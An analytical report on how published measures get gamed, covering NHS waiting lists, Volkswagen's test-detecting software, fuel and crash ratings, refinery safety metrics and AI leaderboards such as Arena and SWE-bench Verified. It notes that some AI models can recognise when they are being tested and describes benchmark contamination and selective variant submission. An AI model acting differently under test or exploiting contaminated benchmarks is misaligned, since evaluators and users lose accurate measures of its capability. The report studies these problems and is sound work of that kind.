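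A stable share of removals can still matter when the list is changing slowly. Sky News counted 4.6 million unreported removals in the government's first 18 months, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18. That rise is similar in size to the 330,000 fall in the list. A government spokesperson replied that the NHS was completing 55,000 more cases a month than a year earlier, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500. On those figures, validation accounts for about a fifth of the increase in cases leaving the list. It is unclear how the department calculated the validation figure, which ministers had said it did not hold.

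The argument is strongest over March 2026, the month of the deadline. With 7.11 million cases on the list, about 33,000 more long waits would have lowered the figure from 65.3% to 65%. Unreported removals averaged about eight times that number each month that year. Experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of these removals. The accusation had less support in some earlier months. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by a waiting-list analyst, found that removals were not particularly high in November or December, when the press was already blaming them for a fall in the list.

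Hospitals had also run extra evening and weekend clinics before the deadline, reportedly with £120 million of additional funding. These treated real patients, but hospitals may not be able to keep running them. The list grew to 7.22 million in April, and RCS England, the surgeons' professional body, reported in September that waits of more than a year had risen by over 17% since March. The main indicator held up better. It was 65.8% at the end of June, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to meet the NHS 18-week standard* (2026).

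The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official figures, took neither side. It had decided in March 2026 that the waiting-time statistics still met its standards. Replying to Andrew that summer, it said the statistics did not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show how many later went back on the list. English police inspectors had settled a similar question by sampling reported crimes and checking whether the police should have recorded them. Someone outside the NHS could check a sample of removed patients to find out how many still needed care.

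## Car makers under emissions and crash tests

Car makers resemble AI developers more closely than schools, police forces or hospitals do, because they are private companies competing for customers while a regulator tests their products. Their results are also unusually easy to check, because researchers can measure a car's emissions on the road after it has passed in the laboratory.

### Designing for a known test

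In an emissions test, a driver puts the car on a dynamometer, a treadmill for cars, and follows a set sequence of speeds and accelerations while equipment collects the exhaust. Regulators fix and publish the sequence so that any laboratory can repeat it and every maker faces the same conditions. Engineers therefore know which conditions count and can tune an engine to run efficiently at those speeds. The rating will then improve even if the car does no better on a steep hill or a fast motorway.

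Europe's old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), also gave makers leeway in preparing the car. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe makers removing optional equipment to save weight, taping over seams in the bodywork, taking off side mirrors and over-inflating tyres. European rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but the makers paid them. The equivalent American rules were much more explicit about the car and the procedure.

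### The Volkswagen software

Volkswagen went further than preparing its cars well for the test. In 2006, its engineers in Germany began designing a diesel engine that the company could sell as "clean" in the United States. According to a criminal complaint described by Automotive Fleet, they realised that they could not meet the stricter American standards due in 2007, so they designed software to recognise the official test.

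A car on a dynamometer behaves oddly. Its wheels turn but nobody steers, and its speed follows a published pattern. The violation notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in 2015 listed the signals that the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. If they matched a test, the car ran its full emissions controls. Otherwise it reduced them, and according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* it then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs. (Some AI models can also recognise tests, though their developers need not have intended it.)

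The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the tests that found the gap to show European legislators that diesels with low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible. It assumed that cars sold in America would prove this, and was not looking for fraud. ICCT invited bids for the work in November 2012, and CAFEE, the engine research centre at West Virginia University, tested three cars the following spring, both in the laboratory and on the road (CAFEE, 2019). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) presented the results in May 2014. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a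 BMW, mostly met the standard, which showed that it was achievable.

Road measurements could show that something was wrong but not why, and Volkswagen took advantage of that uncertainty. It offered a voluntary recall in December 2014. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports that the software update that year was meant to detect tests more accurately, by reading the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth to California's regulator only in September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university's report. By then, regulators were refusing to approve the company's next diesels without an explanation.

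Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, to importing cars using false statements and to obstructing justice by destroying documents. The US Department of Justice announced criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion. Including buybacks, repairs and compensation, the affair eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

### Legal gaming of fuel ratings

American law expressly bans this kind of software as a "defeat device", and Volkswagen also lied to officials about it. A car maker that taped over the seams of a test car in Europe broke no express rule. The difference matters in court, but in both cases the published figure did not reflect how the cars people drove performed on the road. The lawful methods were also available to every car maker.

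Their effects show up in emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2), which are proportional to the fuel a car burns. ICCT's latest report on the subject, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), used fuel records that German drivers had uploaded to a website. Cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and those first registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more. An earlier ICCT estimate of this gap, reported in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, was as high as 42%.

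The gap could grow without gaming if drivers started to drive faster or use more air conditioning. Reynaert and Sallee examined this with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, covering 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. For each fill-up, they divided the fuel bought by the distance driven since the last one and compared the result with the car's official rating. The gap was fairly stable, at 12 to 20%, for models released between 1998 and 2006. The European Union (EU) announced its first binding CO2 standard for cars in 2007, and several countries tied car taxes to the same ratings soon afterwards. The gap had reached almost 55% by the 2014 models.

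The rise was similar across makers, and it remained after Reynaert and Sallee controlled for changes in model mix, season and distance driven. Depending on the method, the gap for 2014 models was 34 to 46 percentage points larger than for the oldest cars. They concluded that about 65% of the improvement in rated fuel economy since the policy began was false, so a 10% improvement on paper gave drivers only about 3.5%. They had no exempt makers for comparison, so their case that the standard caused the gaming depends on the timing. The timing is persuasive because makers had used the same test for years before the ratings carried penalties.

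### Who gained

Reynaert and Sallee argue that most buyers probably gained from gaming, even though they paid for more fuel than the label suggested. They simulated a standard that required a 5% cut in rated fuel use, and compared makers that met it honestly with makers that met it entirely by gaming. Honest makers had to change their prices to push customers towards more efficient models, which many customers did not want. Gaming avoided this and left buyers better off by about €215 per household. That was a gain of €232 from prices, less €17 because misleading ratings led some people to choose the wrong car. Without a standard, gaming cost buyers €24.

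This result depends on honest compliance being expensive. When the economists assumed that fuel-saving technology cost less than buyers would pay for it, gaming cost buyers €375, because they missed out on better cars. The simulation of buyers' gains also leaves out effects on the climate. A separate study, *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020), found that better enforcement would have cost both buyers and makers more but cut emissions enough to make the standard worthwhile overall.

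The simulations also show how competition spreads gaming. A single maker that gamed while its rivals stayed honest raised its profits by 20% without a standard and by 38% with one. The only honest maker among rivals that gamed lost 10% of its profits without a standard and 16% with one. These figures do not include the cost of gaming or any fine, so they overstate the net reward. Even so, a company might prefer that nobody gamed and still find it too expensive to be the only honest one. AI developers competing on public rankings could face the same problem.

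### Road tests and on-board meters

European regulators had evidence of a problem before the Volkswagen scandal broke. ICCT (2014) gathered measurements from 97 road trips in 15 diesel cars and found that the cars emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. From 2017, new models had to pass a road test for these pollutants as well as a laboratory test. Traffic, hills and weather vary from one trip to the next, so a maker cannot tune a car to one known driving sequence.

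The road test set no limit for CO2. To measure CO2 more realistically, the EU replaced the NEDC with a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Among cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 30% under the old test and only about 8% under the new one.

But the changeover also gave makers a reason to do badly on the new test. The EU planned to set its 2025 targets as a percentage cut from each maker's results on that test, so a high first reading would make the later target easier to meet. The Soviet director who held back output to keep next year's plan low had the same incentive. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, accused makers of planning to get low readings on the old test, which still counted, and high ones on the new. The group estimated that raising the starting point by 10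 grams per kilometre would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings due by 2025.

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also carried meters that record the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. The European Environment Agency publishes the data, most recently for 9.9 million cars and vans. For cars without a plug, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Figures from the German website were lower, at 11 to 12%, probably because its users mostly drive their own cars, while the meters also cover company cars. Both sources show the gap widening slightly over those years.

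Small differences in the gap between official and on-road emissions can hide a large shortfall over time. Díaz and colleagues estimated the change in average CO2 emissions per kilometre, both in official figures and on the road.

| New cars in the EU | Change in official emissions | Change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All cars, 2009–2020 (old test) | −26% | −12% |
| All cars, 2018–2023 (new test) | −28% | −15% |
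| Excluding zero-emission cars, 2018–2023 (new test) | −16% | −1% |

After 2018, official emissions figures for cars with combustion engines fell sharply, but their emissions on the road hardly changed, so almost all the real improvement came from selling electric cars.

The meters are not a fully independent second measure, because makers fit them and collect much of the data. However, makers must demonstrate the meters' accuracy, and national inspectors now collect readings too. Outsiders also have some means of checking, as TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, reports that researchers can verify the fuel-card records against the meters. Outside testing seems to have helped in the United States, where an ICCT researcher quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) credited routine independent checks for a much smaller rise in the fuel gap, although those checks missed Volkswagen's software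 for years.

### The plug-in hybrid correction

The largest gap today is for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge. Their official rating depends on a "utility factor", the share of driving that regulators assume will use electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If regulators assume 80% electric driving, its rating is 30 grams per kilometre. If owners drive 30% on electricity, it emits 105 grams per kilometre.

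Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more CO2 on the road than their ratings indicated, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. The gap is wider in the figures for 2024 cars, which the agency released in September 2026. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* calculates that these cars averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the official test. Conventional combustion-engine cars averaged 169 grams on the road.

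Makers do not control how often people charge their cars, so much of this gap reflects a bad assumption by regulators. But makers benefit from the gap, because each plug-in hybrid they sell lowers the average on which the EU judges them. Their industry group lobbied against a correction due to start on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for models with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The Commission said this would give makers time to invest in better models. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. Good independent data had exposed the error, but makers could keep benefiting from it, without falsifying any data, if the correction were delayed.

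### Strengthening one side of the car

Crash tests are as predictable as emissions tests, yet designing cars for them has done far more good. The best-known American ratings come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. It cannot ban a car, but car makers advertise its awards.

In 2012 IIHS introduced a "small-overlap" test, which imitates clipping a tree or an oncoming car. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. The impact misses much of the structure that makers had built to absorb the force in an older test, where 40% of the front hit the barrier. Of the first 11 models tested, all mid-sized luxury cars, only three earned one of the top two ratings.

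Makers responded by reinforcing their cars, in some cases mainly where the barrier struck. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had the top rating, "good", for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned the same rating on the passenger side. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated "poor", the lowest of the four grades. The barrier pushed its structure about 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened.

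The evidence of gaming is weaker than these results suggest. Only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides, so the other weak results may not have been deliberate. IIHS also said that it had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more models quickly. There is a safety reason for that order, since every car on the road has a driver and many carry no front passenger.

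IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side rating in 2017, and from 2018 it required a good or acceptable result on that rating for its highest award. The gap between the driver and passenger sides closed quickly once both counted, and ten of the first 13 mid-sized cars IIHS rated on the passenger side earned "good".

Evidence from real crashes suggests that the ratings measure something useful. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". It later reported a smaller advantage, of roughly a tenth, for the small-overlap test. Cars with good ratings may also be safer for other reasons, so the difference may not be due entirely to what the test measures. But a maker could improve a fuel rating with tape and hard tyres, whereas the practical way to keep a barrier out of the driver's footwell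 was to build a stronger car.

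## Injury rates as a safety measure in oil refining and drilling

Crash ratings are useful because the test imitates a kind of crash that kills people. Oil companies have long judged safety by how often workers get hurt, but most of those injuries have little to do with the explosions and blowouts that can kill many people at once. An injury rate can therefore be accurate even while the risk of a disaster grows.

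### Two kinds of accident

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, strains and similar injuries, which are frequent and mostly minor. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. It depends on design, inspection, alarms and well-trained operators, and failures are rare but sometimes disastrous. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, concluded that managing personal safety well does not ensure that a company manages process safety well.

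American employers calculate their injury rate by multiplying the number of recordable injuries and illnesses by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked. The result is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year. If a refinery's staff work 4 million hours and suffer 20 recordable injuries, its rate is 1.0. The rate stays at 1.0 if flammable gas also leaks and drifts away without hurting anyone. It also stays at 1.0 if a worker dies, because the rate excludes fatalities.

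### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that opened straight into the air. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people.

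In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. Earlier that year a burst furnace pipe had caused a fire costing $30 million, and a contractor had died in a fall. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus formula, where safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. BP raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

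The refinery declined because BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had cut spending for years, not because of the injury rate. A 2002 internal study warned BP of a possible major accident, but the injury rate gave executives a reason to discount this better information. A BP vice-president for safety told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved.

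OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates and carried out few thorough inspections of process safety. After the explosion, it found 301 violations in its most serious category at the refinery, and BP paid a $21 million fine for them.

### Warnings that did not count

There had been many warning signs in the part of the plant that exploded. The Chemical Safety Board identified eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system. BP had no record of three of them in any database, had filed the other five as environmental releases, and had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge, but operators had not reported this and managers had not reviewed the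 computer records.

Recorded leaks and other losses of containment across the refinery also rose, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the Baker panel. BP tracked these figures but did not include them in managers' performance contracts.

Some employees saw more danger than the headline injury rates indicated. Shortly before the explosion, consultants surveyed the refinery's safety culture and found that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents. The consultants observed that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because it "counted" for or against them at the time, while the consequences of neglected equipment might appear under a later manager. A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

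A change to the bonus formula suggests that the choice of measure mattered. Until 2003, the formula included the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended by an audit, that the refinery completed on time. After BP removed this measure, the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change. There was no similar refinery for comparison, and tight budgets may also have contributed, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this result.

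### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Company executives had flown to the rig partly to congratulate its crew on having no lost-time incidents (injuries that keep someone off work), according to the Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations*. That record may have been accurate, but it tracked ordinary injuries and did not measure the crew's control of the well.

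The rig's owner, Transocean, judged safety mainly by its total number of recordable injuries and a "total potential severity rate". *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies* (EHS Today) reports that Transocean gave itself zero on the first measure after the disaster, but scored well enough on the second for senior managers to receive safety bonuses. *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that both companies had near misses that held useful lessons for the Macondo well. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) also criticised BP for leaving process safety out of individual performance plans, much as it had at Texas City.

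### What a clean record can show

Disasters are so rare that even a perfect count of them gives little information about a single plant's safety. Suppose one plant has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 0.2% chance, with each year independent of the others. The probability of five years without a disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, at the first plant and 0.998⁵, or about 0.99, at the second. Both plants will probably have a clean record after five years, even though the first is ten times as likely to have a disaster in any given year.

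If an inspector starts out thinking that a plant is equally likely to be either kind, those five years raise the probability that it is the safer kind only from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. It would take about 127 years without a catastrophe for the odds to reach ten to one in favour of the safer kind. A single catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of ten in the other direction, but too late for the inspector to prevent it.

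Combining the records of many plants makes differences in risk easier to detect. A hundred plants of the more dangerous kind would have about ten catastrophes in five years, while a hundred of the safer kind would have about one. A regulator can therefore learn much more about rare disasters from a whole industry than from one company. For the same reason, the reports that some laws now require from AI developers after serious incidents are limited in what they can show about any single developer.

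### Incidents that nobody reports

Injuries are common enough to count, but a company that rewards low injury numbers also gives people a reason not to report injuries. A national standard quoted by the Baker panel warns that when injury figures are the only measure, organisations may "manage the numbers" instead of improving the work. After the furnace fire at Texas City in March 2004, BP's investigators wrote that the incentives there "may encourage hiding mistakes". A year later, the refinery's business plan listed a failure to report all incidents "in fear of consequences" among its main risks.

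Managers had meanwhile made reporting riskier by introducing tougher discipline in 2004 for breaking safety rules. A worker who reported an accident might also be admitting to breaking one. Some of the improvement in the injury rate may therefore have come from unreported injuries, though nobody established how much. Comparing the company's injury log with medical or insurance records could have provided a second measure.

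The Baker panel studied the reporting of process incidents in more detail. It surveyed employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries, interviewed more than 700 people, and compared their answers with the company's records. In the survey, the panel asked whether workers generally didn't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances).

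| Refinery | Near misses reported per year | Major incidents per year | Operators who said workers don't bother to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 36 | 1.0 | 35% |
| Cherry Point | 295 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Texas City | 1,263 | 2.3 | 47% |
| Toledo | 48 | 1.0 | 44% |
| Whiting | 507 | 3.0 | 37% |

The incident figures are yearly averages for 2000 to 2005, leaving out years without data. Cherry Point reported about 1,770 near misses for every major incident, and Carson reported only 36. The panel thought it unlikely that the real numbers differed so widely and concluded that many near misses probably went unreported. Between 56 and 61% of contractors at each refinery said that workers didn't bother to report near misses, a higher share than among operators.

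The survey asked for opinions about other people's behaviour, so it cannot show how many incidents went unreported. It also does not separate the effect of bonuses from other causes of underreporting. Some workers feared blame, some found the reporting software hard to use, and others did not recognise near misses. At Texas City, many employees considered small fires normal.

The table also shows why a low number of reported near misses is a poor safety target. Carson's low count could mean that few near misses happened or that few were reported. Texas City reported the most, but it was also the largest refinery and the site of the disaster. Rewarding a low count encourages people not to report near misses, and rewarding a high count encourages them to report trivial events.

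### Counting leaks and failed barriers

The main alternative to injury rates is to measure process safety directly. The Chemical Safety Board notes that Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in 2000 that a focus on injury statistics can distract companies from declining process safety. Three of BP's own engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article with similar advice in 2004, the year before the explosion there. Prompted by three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, the article recommended separate indicators for major hazards.

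Such indicators rely on the fact that a disaster usually requires several protective barriers to fail. Operators started up the Texas City tower with a badly calibrated level gauge, a high-level alarm that did not work and a sight glass they could not use to check the level. Managers already knew about the faulty gauge and sight glass, and they could have counted all three failures before the accident.

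To see why this helps, suppose a dangerous surge causes an explosion only if three independent barriers all fail. If each fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If neglect raises each failure rate to 30%, the chance becomes 2.7%, 27 times as high. Explosions would still be too rare to reveal the change quickly, but in 100 tests of each barrier an inspector would find about 30 failures instead of 10. (The numbers are invented, and real barriers often fail together because the same poor maintenance affects them all.)

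In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published Recommended Practice 754, a standard set of process-safety indicators in four tiers. The first two tiers count leaks and other releases, with the more serious ones in the first. The third covers challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure surge that forces a relief valve open, and the fourth covers routine precautions such as inspecting equipment on time. Companies are meant to report the first two tiers publicly and use the others mainly internally. For offshore drilling, the Chemical Safety Board (2012) suggested counting kicks, which are unexpected flows of fluid into a well, and checking how crews respond to them.

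These indicators are more relevant than injury rates, but not necessarily harder to game. Large leaks are difficult to conceal but rare. Lower-tier events are frequent enough to reveal a trend, but their count depends more on staff reporting them. Texas City's rise from 399 leaks to 607 is far too large to be chance, which would typically move a yearly total of 399 by about 20. But reported near misses rose from 701 to 1,801 over the same period, so better reporting may explain some of the increase in leaks.

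Measures of routine precautions are even easier to manipulate. At Texas City, maintenance staff could close a repair order without finishing the repair, so the completion rate could be high while equipment remained broken. The Baker panel found that Cherry Point's records showed almost no overdue inspections, but technical consultants found several pressure vessels overdue for inspection and many overdue pipe inspections there.

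At Whiting, the number of overdue pipe-thickness checks fell from 51,870 at the end of 2005 to 4,060 six months later. BP had decided that many of the checks were unnecessary, and it gave the panel inconsistent figures for pipe inspections three times before correcting its database. The deletions may have been an honest correction, but deleting a check reduces the backlog by the same amount whether or not the check was necessary. English hospitals' waiting lists have the same problem.

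These examples show that process-safety indicators can be gamed or simply wrong, but not how often companies game them. They also predate the 2010 standard, which gave companies common definitions. The Chemical Safety Board's evidence on the bonus formula suggests that rewarding such indicators can direct attention to neglected work, provided someone checks that it was done. The Baker panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to check the company's progress and report on it annually.

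## AI capability leaderboards

AI developers already compete on capability leaderboards. These do not measure safety, but they are the clearest record of what developers do when a published score matters commercially. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that developers treat benchmarks as marketing. Good results raise a company's valuation, and the valuation doesn't fall when academics later question the results. Regulators are starting to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

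### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π. Model A beats model B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B), so a model with a strength of 3 should win 75% of votes against one with a strength of 1. The published score is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead only 53%.

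On leaderboards where users ask their own questions and vote on the answers, developers have no fixed list of answers to memorise. But users can vote for a wrong answer because they like it.

The leading models' scores are so close that a small gain can move a model several places. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points and the fourth-placed model had 1507, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the ranking.

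Arena also sells detailed evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. European car makers similarly paid the laboratories that tested their cars.

### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that a developer could enter several unreleased variants under anonymous names, see how each scored, and publish only the one it preferred. They traced 10 variants tested between January and March 2025 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found none from academic laboratories.

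Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. The practice was routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

Publishing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score has some random error because it is based on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. With a typical error of 10 points, the chosen variant will seem about 20 points better than it is. In November 2026, a 20-point gain would have been enough to move the fourth-placed model to the top.

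| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain if the typical error is 5 points | Expected gain if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Much of the dispute between the researchers and Arena is about the size of the random error in a model's score. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 10. Arena objected that the margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the highest of several scores can produce a gain from noise alone. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches a typical error of 5.

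The researchers' simulations produced much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The smaller estimates are more believable for variants of equal quality. Singh and colleagues could not calculate what Meta gained because they had no access to the scores of its variants.

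Arena also argues that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If the 3,000 votes used to choose a variant overstate its score by 10 points, the combined score will be only about one point too high after 27,000 fresh votes. But developers advertise their scores at launch, when few fresh votes have come in.

Real variants differ, so testing many of them can also identify one that users truly prefer. Arena considers this a useful service. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference, at least in how much voters liked the answers.

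### The model Meta submitted

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's documentation described the submitted version as "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on the ranking. Meta had not broken any explicit rule, but the leaderboard's operators said it should have made the customisation clearer and promised to update their policies.

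A week after the release, the standard version of Maverick was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder (2025). The submitted version, which gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, had ranked 30 places higher. The gap in rank exaggerates the difference between the two, because scores on the leaderboard were often only marginally apart. Still, much like the car makers who taped over the seams of their test cars, Meta got a real score with a version that customers could not get.

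Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was highly critical of Meta's AI operation by then, but his account fits what Meta had disclosed about Maverick.

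### Training on voters' questions

A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every question users ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 30% in total.

Private variants brought in extra questions, and Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models and had not listed most of those as retired. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the biggest developers often have several of these models.

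Past questions are useful because some come up again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions in a December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the advantage of training on past questions, they trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. Another AI model then judged each version's answers against a Meta model's answers on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions.

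| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve. Similarly, Kentucky pupils' reading scores rose on the state test but not on the national one. However, practice at answering users' questions would not necessarily teach a model new facts, so the MMLU results do not rule out a real improvement in the model's answers.

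Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. That is a reasonable defence, although the correlation might weaken once developers train for the test.

Arena's operators have also argued that optimising for the preferences of millions of people is good, according to The Decoder. If the score is only meant to show which answers people like, training on voters' questions is legitimate product development. It is a problem when readers take the score as a measure of general capability.

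### Test questions in the training data

Most other benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, which creates a risk of contamination. This happens when test questions or their answers enter a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on large amounts of text and code copied from the internet.

Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty or by rewriting old ones, for example by changing the numbers in a maths problem so that a memorised answer is wrong. If a hypothetical model scores 80% on the published questions and 65% on equally hard new ones, memory probably accounts for about 15 points. Koretz's team used a similar comparison when it gave pupils a test their district had stopped using.

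Questions written after a model's training ended used to offer good protection, but many models can now search the internet during a test. Reiter cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked a website that held some of the test data.

In February 2026, OpenAI checked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Each task describes a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that one AI model prompted three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the task's wording. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. This shows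 that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% were flawed, typically because the tests checked for something that the task description did not mention. About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore nearly impossible to pass without inside knowledge, and a model without it would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning recalled a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description left out.

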